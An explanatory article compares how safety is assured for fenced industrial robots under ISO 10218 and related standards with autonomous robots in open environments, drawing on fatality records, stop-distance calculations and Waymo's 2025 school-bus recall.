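# Robots on fixed programs and robots in unpredictable environments: why safety has to be shown differently

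## Scripted robots, autonomous robots and the places they work

Robot safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep machines with powered, computer-controlled movement from injuring people. It developed around the industrial robot, typically a jointed arm on a factory floor that welds, paints or stacks by repeating a program behind a fence. The international standard ISO 10218 sets out an established way to make such a machine safe and to show that it is safe. Companies now use another kind of robot in streets, shops and amusement parks, and rescue teams send robots into collapsed buildings. Many of these robots choose their own movements using cameras and other sensors, and they work in places that nobody has arranged to suit them.

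Accident records would have to show whether autonomous robots hurt more people than factory robots do, and the answer may differ between a car, a vacuum cleaner and a 90-kilogram two-legged machine. According to the newspaper Mint, makers of humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person) said in mid-2026 that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one. But the makers have an interest in that answer, and few of their machines work close to people yet. In all these cases, the difference from factory robots lies in assurance, the work of giving justified confidence, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For a fenced factory robot, the evidence mostly concerns the fence, the program and the off switch, so engineers need other evidence for robots that work without them.

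### Two robots that move a load

A scripted robot executes a fixed program, a set of instructions that somebody wrote or recorded before the work began, in surroundings arranged to fit that program. One example is an arm that lifts metal castings off a conveyor and sets them on a pallet. A technician has stored its program in the controller as a list of positions, speeds and moments at which the gripper opens or closes, and the controller runs through that list every few seconds, all day. A fixture holds each casting in the same spot. The arm stands in a robot cell, the fenced or monitored space in which an industrial robot works. If someone opens the gate, the motors lose power and the brakes hold the arm still.

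A scripted robot can still use feedback. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that the designers of a welding robot may not prescribe its exact motor commands, because precise welding requires the controller to measure its error and correct it as the robot works. But the designers foresaw that kind of variation and built in the response, and they engineered the factory together with the robot.

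Someone in the kitchen asks a household robot to bring a mug of tea to the sofa. A two-year-old is playing on the floor along the way, and a dog is asleep. Nobody has stored a path, because the child was in another room a minute ago. The robot has to find the mug, grip it without tipping it, plan a route, and change the route when the dog gets up. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a very similar errand in an imagined care home of 2036, where humanoids carry coffee to frail residents. A robot that could do this would be autonomous, meaning that it chooses its own actions from what it senses, without a person directing each one.

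Gammelli and colleagues describe such a machine as running a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which every action changes what the sensors pick up next. The parts of the cycle run at different speeds. In their example of a small drone, object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second and the planner produces about 10 trajectories a second, while the three-dimensional map of the surroundings may update only twice a second. If the household robot ran at similar rates, a dog trotting at three metres a second would cover a metre and a half between map updates. The faster detector would probably pick up the dog sooner, but no one could specify the robot's exact path in advance, because it would depend on when the dog moved and which component registered it first.

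Engineers can write parts of this controller as rules, and they increasingly train other parts, or the whole of it. A learned policy is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. One prominent recent type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Mint describes traditional industrial robots as "deterministic", because they follow fixed rules to a constant result, and humanoids that do several jobs as "probabilistic", because they operate on statistical likelihoods. These labels are slightly off the mark, because a trained network can also return exactly the same output whenever it gets exactly the same input. The difficulty is that the input in a living room practically never repeats, and an engineer cannot read the output off the network's stored numbers the way a technician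 reads a path off a list.

Both robots bring hazards, which are possible sources of harm, such as the swinging casting or the hot tea. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the mug of tea is a greater risk beside a toddler than in an empty room. An engineer can inspect the hazards in the cell with a checklist because they stay where they are, whereas the risk in the living room changes depending on who comes in.

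### Choice, place and supervision

The literature uses "autonomous" in more than one sense. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues uses it for a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses a definition on which an autonomous system can act "with little or no human supervision". The first definition is mainly about who makes the decisions, while the second is about how much people supervise. Both works also discuss uncertain surroundings as part of the same subject. Freedom to choose, unpredictable surroundings and light supervision often occur together in practice, but a safety engineer does better to consider each separately.

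A robot with wide choice over its actions can still work in a tightly controlled place. Mint reports that humanoids from the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts factory. The cage keeps people out of reach if a robot chooses a bad movement.

A robot can also have almost no choice in an open environment, a place whose people, objects and events cannot all be listed before the robot starts work. A humanoid that plays back a stored dance routine is as scripted as the arm with the castings. If it dances among restaurant tables, the routine does not change when a waiter steps backwards. Mint mentions two mishaps in such settings, a humanoid that danced uncontrollably at a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China, but does not say how either robot was controlled.

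Supervision can change while a robot's software and surroundings stay the same. A self-driving taxi might run the same software on the same streets with a safety driver one week and without one the next, so the only difference is whether anyone can take the wheel.

If a person commands a robot's every movement, the robot has no choices left to make, however capable its software. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's umbrella body, counts a robot as a humanoid only if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. But the federation also notes in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that most current humanoid applications are specialised and often require human teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a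 distance.

Supervision itself comes in four kinds, and they differ mainly in who has to notice that something is going wrong.

| Kind of supervision | Who notices trouble | Who decides what to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person commands each action | The person | The person | A humanoid under teleoperation |
| A person watches and can intervene | The person, with time left to act | The robot, until the person takes over | A self-driving car with a safety driver |
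| A distant person helps on request (remote assistance) | Mostly the robot | The person answers or suggests, the robot carries it out | A driverless taxi facing a blocked street |
| Nobody | The robot | The robot | A search robot out of radio range |

A person watching a robot can catch a mistake that its software has missed, but a remote assistant usually learns of a problem only after the software has flagged it. If the robot misreads a scene with high confidence, it may never request help. When no one is watching or assisting, Hodge and colleagues write, developers can no longer rely on a suitably qualified human to respond safely to unusual situations. They must instead argue that the system will meet its safety standards by itself, throughout its working life and under all anticipated operating conditions.

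The same paper notes that designers may have only an incomplete description of the place where the system will operate, or none, which limits what they can anticipate. Developers usually respond by declaring an operational design domain, which states the conditions the system is intended for, such as roads, weather, speeds and places. This reduces the range of situations the system can meet, but the range remains open-ended. For example, "city streets in dry weather at under 50 kilometres an hour" excludes snow and motorways but still includes everything that can happen on a dry city street.

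### How many robots there are

Most working robots are still single-purpose industrial machines for repetitive tasks, as Rachman and colleagues observe. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

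Professional service robots work in places that are less controlled than a robot cell but more controlled than an open street. Companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, by the federation's count, and 117,500 of those were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, many of which guide or inform people in public places, came second, and cleaning robots came third.

Humanoids are far fewer, and estimates of their number differ. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 shipped in 2024. For 2025 the federation counted about 7,000, whereas the market research firm Omdia estimated 13,000, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions. The federation counted only full-size machines above 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use, excluding consumer and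 military models. Many of these did no productive work. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that research institutions and companies had bought them to generate data for improving AI models, The Business Times reported.

Projections for humanoid robots in 2026 range from over 50,000, in TrendForce's *Diverging Humanoid Robot Strategies* (2025), through about 82,000, which Rachman and colleagues take from Yano Research, to Bank of America's 90,000. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of the year, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If the definitions match, another quarter like the third would bring the total past 50,000, but reaching 82,000 would take about 44,000 shipments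 in three months, more than in the previous nine. The higher projections therefore look doubtful.

For safety, where humanoid robots are used matters more than how many are shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* shows that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research, and roughly 19% to service and guidance. Vedomosti reports that the robot maker AGIBOT is likely to have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026, and that a joint project of the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from trial to everyday operation in pharmacies. It also reports that use in factories and warehouses remains mostly experimental. So a fair number of humanoids are working around the public before they have a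 long record in industry. Self-driving taxis, which Rachman and colleagues also list among the robots already at work in big cities, have operated on open streets from the start.

### Five conditions behind the factory robot's safety

An engineer can list the reasons the arm with the castings is safe, and each applies differently to the robot with the tea.

1. Its motion is known. The program fixes where the arm goes and how fast, so an engineer can work out in advance what the casting could hit. For the household robot the engineer has at best a range of possible motions.

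2. Its surroundings are controlled. The fence keeps people out and the fixture keeps the castings in place, whereas no parent will fence off the living room so that a robot can serve tea.

3. Stopping makes it harmless. Once the power is off and the brakes hold, the arm threatens nobody. The household robot, halted in the middle of the room, still has a hot drink above a child's head, and a two-legged machine that loses power can fall on someone.

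4. A person is in charge. Somebody trained decides when the arm runs, who may enter the cell and when work restarts. In a home that role falls to whoever happens to be in, who may be ill, asleep or two years old.

5. Its dangerous faults can be counted. A relay sticks, a sensor fails, a cable breaks. Manufacturers have data on how often such parts fail, and engineers can add the figures up into a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A learned policy can go wrong with every part in working order. Rachman and colleagues give the arithmetic: a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. No table of component failures contains those mistakes, and whether one of them matters depends on what the robot was holding and who stood nearby.

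Streets, homes and disaster sites do not meet these conditions. On streets, other road users follow their own plans, which no operator can control or list, and a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. In homes, ordinary things become dangerous in combinations that nobody mentions when giving the instruction, and no trained person is there to catch the error. At disaster sites, rubble shifts under the robot's weight, and concrete and steel walls can cut the radio link to the person in charge.

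A robot can meet some of these conditions but not others. If a humanoid chooses its own movements inside a cage, nobody can specify those movements in advance, its software can make mistakes even when no part is faulty, and it may fall over when it loses power. None of this can hurt anyone as long as the cage stays shut, so people need to know much less about how the robot will behave to keep it safe.

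## How a robot on a fixed program is made safe

Safety work on the arm that stacks castings begins before the arm is installed. The engineer who plans the cell follows ISO 12100, the general international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery, which applies to presses and packaging lines as well as robots. Following the standard, the engineer first lists the hazards, then removes as many as possible by changing the design, then guards against those that remain, and finally tells the user about any hazards the guards cannot deal with.

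### From the list of hazards to the handbook

The engineer starts the list with the limits of the machine: how far the arm reaches with a casting in its gripper, how heavy the castings are, who will work nearby and how long the cell will stay in service. The engineer then goes through each phase of the cell's life, from installation through production and cleaning to dismantling, and looks for ways someone could get hurt. In production, the arm could swing a casting into a person, drop one if the gripper loses air pressure, or crush someone against the steel frame that holds the pallet. During cleaning, a person is inside the cell, and the worst hazard may be the arm starting unexpectedly. For each hazard, the engineer estimates the risk and decides whether it is low enough. The list can be fairly complete because the surroundings are so controlled.

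The order of the remedies matters because some depend on fewer things going right. Moving the pallet frame a metre further away removes the crushing hazard even if every sensor later fails. A fence keeps people clear of the swinging casting as long as the gate stays shut. A warning in the handbook works only if the worker reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it, so a designer who follows ISO 12100 must not use a warning in place of a guard that would work. The engineer repeats the assessment after each change, because a new fence can trap someone who could previously have jumped clear.

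ISO 10218 applies this general method to industrial robots and splits the requirements between the manufacturer and the integrator. The manufacturer sells the arm without knowing what it will carry, so ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of Part 1, treats the robot as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the work of the integrator, the company that adds the gripper, program and fence to turn the arm into a working cell.

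The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, took nearly eight years (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared it with the 2011 edition in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). They found that the design chapter of Part 1 had roughly tripled in length, while the chapter on risk assessment had shrunk to a single requirement to follow ISO 12100. Manufacturers now have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. They also have to assess cyber threats, because an intruder who can raise a speed limit over the network can undo many of the other protections.

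Some of the new provisions cover power failures. The arm has to hold a safe position after the power goes off, and the manufacturer has to address gravity and stored energy. A factory robot has to be designed to be harmless without power, because a heavy arm with no brakes would sink under its own weight as soon as its motors lost current.

### One stop, from light curtain to contactors

If a forklift has to collect full pallets from the cell, the fence needs an opening. The integrator can install a light curtain there, which is a pair of posts with a row of infrared beams between them. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction.

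When a worker steps through the opening and blocks a beam, the light curtain switches off its output signals. A safety controller, which is a control computer with built-in self-checks, reads those signals on two channels and compares them. If either channel is off or the two disagree, the controller switches off its own outputs. These outputs normally supply current to two contactors, which are heavy electrical switches in the motors' supply line. Without the current, springs open the contactors, the motors lose power and the brakes clamp the arm. Either contactor can cut the power alone, and the controller checks that both have opened.

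Each step works by cutting power, so a broken wire or a dead power supply stops the arm just as a worker in the beam does. Engineers call the immediate removal of power Stop Category 0. It protects people only if the machine is harmless without power, and a robot balancing on two legs is not harmless without power. After the worker leaves, the arm stays off until somebody has checked that the cell is empty and pressed a reset button.

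The chain does not depend on what the arm is doing. A curtain cannot distinguish a worker from a cardboard box, but this is acceptable because stopping for a box delays production by only a few minutes. An emergency-stop button can use the same controller and contactors, but safety standards treat it as a supplement to other protection. A person has to notice the danger and reach the button before it can help.

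### Grading the stop

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades a safety function by its expected dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to stop the robot when somebody needs it to. A light curtain that stops the arm for no reason has failed safely. Performance level (PL) a, the lowest grade, allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. PL b requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, PL d fewer than one in a million, and PL e, the highest, fewer than one in 10 million.

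The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set PL d as the general requirement for all robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps PL d for most robots but accepts PL b for a new Class I of small ones. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons (about the weight of five kilograms) and a top speed of 250 millimetres a second. These robots can do less damage if they fail to stop.

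Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, reproduce a calculation the company published for an emergency-stop button wired to one of its safety controllers. The chain is the same as the light curtain's except for the detecting device. They give the result under both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, a parallel standard with its own method.

| Part of the chain | Contents | Dangerous failures per billion hours, ISO 13849-1 | The same, IEC 62061 |
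|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Evaluation | Input module, processor, output module | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | | 7.35 | 12.4 |

The ISO total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour amounts to one in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years. No button will last that long, so the rate is only meaningful across a large number of them. A company with a thousand such stops running continuously would accumulate 8.76 million hours a year and could expect a dangerous failure about once every 15 or 16 years. That failure could hurt someone only if the stop was needed before the fault was found.

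Engineers calculate this figure rather than observing contactors for 136 million hours. For parts that wear out through switching, they start from the number of cycles the part survives in tests, the share of its failures that are dangerous, and how long it will be in service. For electronic parts, they use the manufacturer's failure rate. They then lower the estimated rate of dangerous failures to account for redundancy and for self-checks, which in the Siemens example detect at least 99% of dangerous failures.

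They also have to allow for a common cause, such as heat or a bad batch, that disables both contactors together. For the same pair of contactors, the IEC calculation gives about five times as many dangerous failures as the ISO calculation. Much of this difference is probably because the IEC calculation uses a cautious common-cause share of 10%. Both totals fall well within PL e, so the grade is more reliable than the exact figures.

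The calculation covers only parts that break, so it leaves out a curtain in the wrong place.

### Where the curtain has to stand

A perfectly reliable light curtain is useless if a worker can walk through it and reach the arm before the arm has stopped. Ding and colleagues give the usual formula for the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

S = K · T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from the first blocked beam to the complete stop, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before it blocks a beam. For a curtain that reliably detects objects of d millimetres or more, C = 8(d − 14).

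The following inputs are illustrative. Suppose that the curtain detects anything 30 millimetres thick, so that C is 8 × 16 = 128 mm, and that the arm stops in 0.3 seconds. The formula has one K for walking, 1,600 mm/s, and another for a reaching arm, 2,000 mm/s. With walking speed:

S = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm

The curtain therefore has to stand at least 608 mm from the nearest point that the arm or its casting can reach. Electronics account for little of the 300-millisecond stopping time. In a test cell that Ding and colleagues built, the curtain needed 11 milliseconds, the input module up to 10 and the safety controller up to 40. Similar components would leave about 240 milliseconds for the contactors and brakes. If the brakes wore until the stop took 400 milliseconds, the required distance would rise to 768 mm. A curtain at 608 mm would then be 160 mm too close, even though it and the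 controller still worked perfectly.

The formula is an older form. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, replaced the edition of 2010, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new version as:

S = (K · T) + D_DS + Z

D_DS, the reaching distance, replaces C. The designer uses the largest value that applies, since a person might also reach over or under the curtain. Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes. If D_DS is 128 mm and Z is zero, the result is still 608 mm, and any allowance for fading brakes must be added to it.

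According to Pilz, a designer who first calculates the distance with a walking speed of 2,000 mm/s may switch to 1,600 mm/s if the result exceeds 500 mm, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm. Here the faster speed gives 728 mm, so the designer may use the slower one, which gives 608 mm. If the stopping time is measured, the designer has to use the longest time from ten trials.

All these numbers have to be available before the cell opens. An engineer can measure the stopping time with the heaviest casting at full speed because the program will never move a heavier load or run the robot faster.

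### Letting people closer

Fences take up floor space and prevent a worker from holding a part while the arm drives in the screws. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, gave integrators a framework for workers and robots to share a space, with limits on force, pressure and speed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes most of it. Two of its methods largely replace the fence.

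With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person. The robot slows down as the person approaches and stops before the two can touch. The safe distance is calculated as it is for a light curtain, except that the hazard also moves. Pilz explains that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a term for this movement. An arm moving towards a worker at 1,000 mm/s with a stopping time of 0.3 seconds can travel up to 300 mm before it stops, ignoring any slowing during braking. At 250 mm/s it travels at most 75 mm in the same time, so a slower robot can work closer to people.

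Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact mild. The limits depend on the region of the body, since a push that is harmless to the thigh can injure the face. The integrator has to work out which parts of the body the arm could hit or trap during the task, and set the arm's speed and force to suit the most vulnerable one. Pressure needs a separate limit because the same force does more harm through a narrow edge than through a padded cover.

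Suppose one factory uses a robot arm to pack foam cushions and another uses the same model to hand over sheets of cut steel. Even if both arms stay within the same force limit, the one handling steel could slice a worker's forearm. For this reason, the 2025 edition of the ISO standard dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO states that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, can be validated as collaborative.

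Separation monitoring relies on knowing how quickly the arm stops with the load it carries, and force limiting relies on a prior check of the tool, the workpiece and the places where a hand could get caught. Both methods allow people to move unpredictably, within limits, but the task has to be the one the integrator assessed. If the steel plant gives the arm a new gripper, the integrator has to review the list of hazards again.

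### Deaths and injuries around factory robots

People can be killed when the assumptions behind a robot cell stop holding. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for robot-related terms and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. In 32 cases, according to the description, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise touched the victim.

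At least 24 of the 41 people (59%) died during maintenance of the robot. The true number may be higher, because some descriptions of the deaths are very short. Seventeen of the 24 descriptions specify the work, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones, but Layne points out that the census also began to record more detail, so maintenance did not necessarily become more dangerous.

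No equally good figure exists for people who entered a cell while the robot could still move. About a quarter of the descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, but those victims had not necessarily gone inside one, and other victims may have gone inside without the description mentioning it. In the first death that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated, in 1984, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power and was struck by the arm. Another victim had climbed onto a robot to look for maintenance tools when the moulding machine began its automatic cycle. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted.

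CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), which appears to concern the die-casting death, concluded that the barrier had probably been less effective at preventing deliberate entry than accidental entry. It also found that the back of the moving robot could crush a person against a fixed pole in its working area, a hazard that neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised. Engineers draw up a hazard list to find hazards of this kind.

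During maintenance the gate is open, a person stands within reach, and the machine may have jammed partway through a cycle. The fence and the light curtain no longer protect anyone who is already inside. Protection then depends on lockout, in which the worker disconnects the power and secures the switch, usually with a padlock, so that nobody can turn it back on. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for all non-routine work on traditional robots. Maintenance probably takes up a small share of a robot's working hours, so its share of the deaths suggests a much higher risk per hour than normal production. Nobody recorded the hours, however, so the difference can't be reliably calculated.

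The total is also uncertain. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported that NIOSH researchers had earlier found at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne suspected that the keyword search had missed some. Either way, the census suggests around two or three deaths a year at most, in a country with a very large manufacturing industry. The number of deaths stayed roughly level across five-year periods, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed that trend, the risk per robot fell considerably.

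*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 injury claims in the state's insurance system, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work. Six claims involved permanent total disability and one involved a death. About a fifth of all claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, which has little to do with a robot's control system.

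Claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have helped. This is plausible, but the data do not include the number of robots or the hours people spent near them. The researchers also classified three-quarters of the claims as involving collaboration between worker and robot, but this does not show that removing fences caused the injuries. More than half of the period came before the 2012 and 2016 standards for collaborative applications, and in 55% of all claims the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage.

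Suresh and colleagues cite 77 robot-related incidents involving severe injuries across the US between 2015 and 2022, which Sanders and colleagues found in reports to the country's workplace safety regulator. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues called for more effort to prevent finger amputations and for guards that detect single limbs. A guard that detects only a whole body can miss a hand in the wrong place.

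The record supports the claim that robots on fixed programs are safe, with a qualification. Deaths are rare, but a large share of them happened while someone was working on the machine and conditions in the cell no longer matched those of normal production.

### What ISO 10218 leaves out

ISO says its robot standard is for workplaces "where the public is excluded" and only working adults are allowed in. This affects the safety calculations as well as which products the standard covers. The approach speeds, training and lockout procedure all suit adult employees rather than, for example, toddlers, who cannot follow a lockout procedure.

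According to the scope reproduced by ANSI, the American standards body, Part 1 excludes underwater, military, law-enforcement, airborne, space, medical and healthcare robots, as well as prosthetics and machines that lift or transport people. ISO (2025) gives nearly the same exclusions for Part 2 and adds multi-purpose lifting machinery such as cranes. Hartmann and colleagues list underground sites, extreme climates and explosive atmospheres among the excluded environments, and a rescue robot might encounter any of these.

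A humanoid in a factory is a borderline case. The 2025 edition's definition of an industrial robot includes arms mounted on a mobile platform, but Hartmann and colleagues list applications with mobile platforms among the standard's exclusions. Akshay Chalana, in a reader's comment on The Robot Report's article, suggests reconciling the two by applying the standard to the humanoid as a manipulator but not to the hazards of its moving about. On that reading, a manufacturer could use Part 1 for the arms but would need something else for the legs.

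ISO 10218 has two further exclusions that are much clearer, one for service robots in places the public can access and one for consumer products for household use. A robot guide in a shopping centre falls under the first, and the robot that carries tea to the sofa falls under the second. Other rules may apply to these robots, but their makers cannot cite compliance with ISO 10218 as evidence that they are safe.

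## Street robots and situations nobody listed

A light curtain only has to detect a blocked beam. A driverless car has no such simple signal for most of what matters on a street. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply images and points, and the software has to infer that a yellow shape is a school bus, that its red lights are flashing, and that the children beside it may cross. It also has to predict what everyone nearby will do in the next few seconds and choose a movement that fits the prediction. If any of this goes wrong, the car can hit someone even when every sensor, computer and brake is working.

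The calculation of dangerous failures per hour leaves out such errors. The car industry has one standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, and another for harm that occurs without any malfunction. The second, ISO 21448, dates from 2022 and covers the "safety of the intended functionality".

### The four areas of ISO 21448

Engineers who use the standard call the weakness a functional insufficiency. The specification may leave something out, such as what to do when a police officer contradicts a traffic light, or the system may not perform well enough, as when low sun blinds a camera. The weakness leads to harm only under certain conditions, called triggering conditions, so a car with a glare problem may drive safely for months until it meets a pedestrian while driving west at sunset.

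The engineers sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car meets a stopped school bus and waits | Area 2: the car meets deep floodwater and drives on, and its makers know it does |
| Unknown | Area 4: something nobody thought of happens, and the car copes | Area 3: something nobody thought of happens, and the car does the wrong thing |

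Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, they can change the design or keep the car away from the situation, then test whether that worked. They cannot write a test for a situation nobody has thought of, so they drive many miles and vary conditions in simulation to look for surprises. Finding a hazardous situation moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. Engineers keep searching after the cars go into service.

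Nobody can measure area 3 directly, because that would require a list of what it contains. An engineer planning a robot cell may also start from an incomplete list, but the fence limits what could be missing. For open environments, *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026), a white paper based on an expert panel, recommends building confidence from several kinds of evidence, including simulation, operating data and clearly defined operating limits.

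### A fence made of words

The operational design domain sets those limits. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, classifies its system as Level 4. A Level 4 system drives without human intervention, but only in specific areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

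Part of the limit can be geographic. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended Waymo's permit area to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The same month, Waymo began taking some riders on freeways in three metropolitan areas, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways*.

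Leaving snow out of the domain avoids the hazards of snow without improving the car, much as a fence means a robot arm doesn't need to recognise people. Unlike a fence, which physically keeps people out, a written limit works only if someone keeps the car within it. Street conditions can also move outside the domain while the car is driving, such as when rain floods an underpass, a road crew puts out cones overnight, or an officer starts directing traffic by hand.

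The car or its operator has to detect when conditions change. A company that excludes flooded roads needs either software that recognises them or a cruder rule, such as avoiding certain roads in heavy rain. The software requires the kind of perception that the exclusion was supposed to make less important. The rule depends less on the car's perception, but it stops the service on many days when the roads are dry enough to use.

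Widening the domain in which a robot operates adds new situations and can also make existing limitations more serious. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, says that speed leaves less margin for error on freeways and that the delay in getting help from a remote operator matters more. If a question to the operator and the answer took two seconds, a car at 70 mph would travel about 63 metres in that time.

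### Why the cars moved off from school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

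According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo replied that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that it had kept a safe distance from the children. If so, the problem was one of perception, at least at the start of the manoeuvre. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

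Waymo's engineers found another cause, which the company set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files when it declares a safety defect. The software had two aims that matter here:

1. Stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.
2. Avoid holding up priority vehicles, a group in which Waymo includes public buses and school buses.

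A robotaxi should wait while a bus is loading children, and it should move if it is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. An engineer who reviewed either rule alone would probably approve it. The two rules don't normally conflict, because a bus that is loading children isn't trying to leave, so a car waiting beside it isn't holding it up. But to follow the second rule, the robotaxi has to predict what the bus is about to do.

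On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting the intentions of other road users. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, but the software would then sometimes calculate that the car was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. It gave more weight to making way than to staying put, so the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active. The feature for making way predated the August release, but Waymo says it had not caused this behaviour before.

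School buses had not changed, but a familiar situation had moved into area 3 of ISO 21448, which covers unknown hazardous scenarios. A list of situations that a car handles safely is therefore valid only for the software version that engineers tested.

Field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November, so that making way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. On 2 December it decided to declare a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The cars did not have to be brought in because they already had the new software. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

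Li and colleagues recommend ranking the rules explicitly for conflicts like this, so that a car relaxes less important rules to keep safety-critical ones. They point out that obeying traffic law is not always safest, since a driver may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. Waymo's fix settles one such conflict. A system with 50 rules has 1,225 possible pairs, and testing each pair in every kind of street would be a huge task. A complete ranking would settle every conflict in theory, but it helps only when the software recognises which rules apply.

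### After the fix

In November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 cases of the company's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one case, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

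Waymo kept operating. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo was installing it until 17 November. The delay cannot explain an incident on 1 December, which the district described in a Reuters report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. By late January, the count in Austin had reached 23 and the NTSB had opened its own investigation, according to Education Week (2026).

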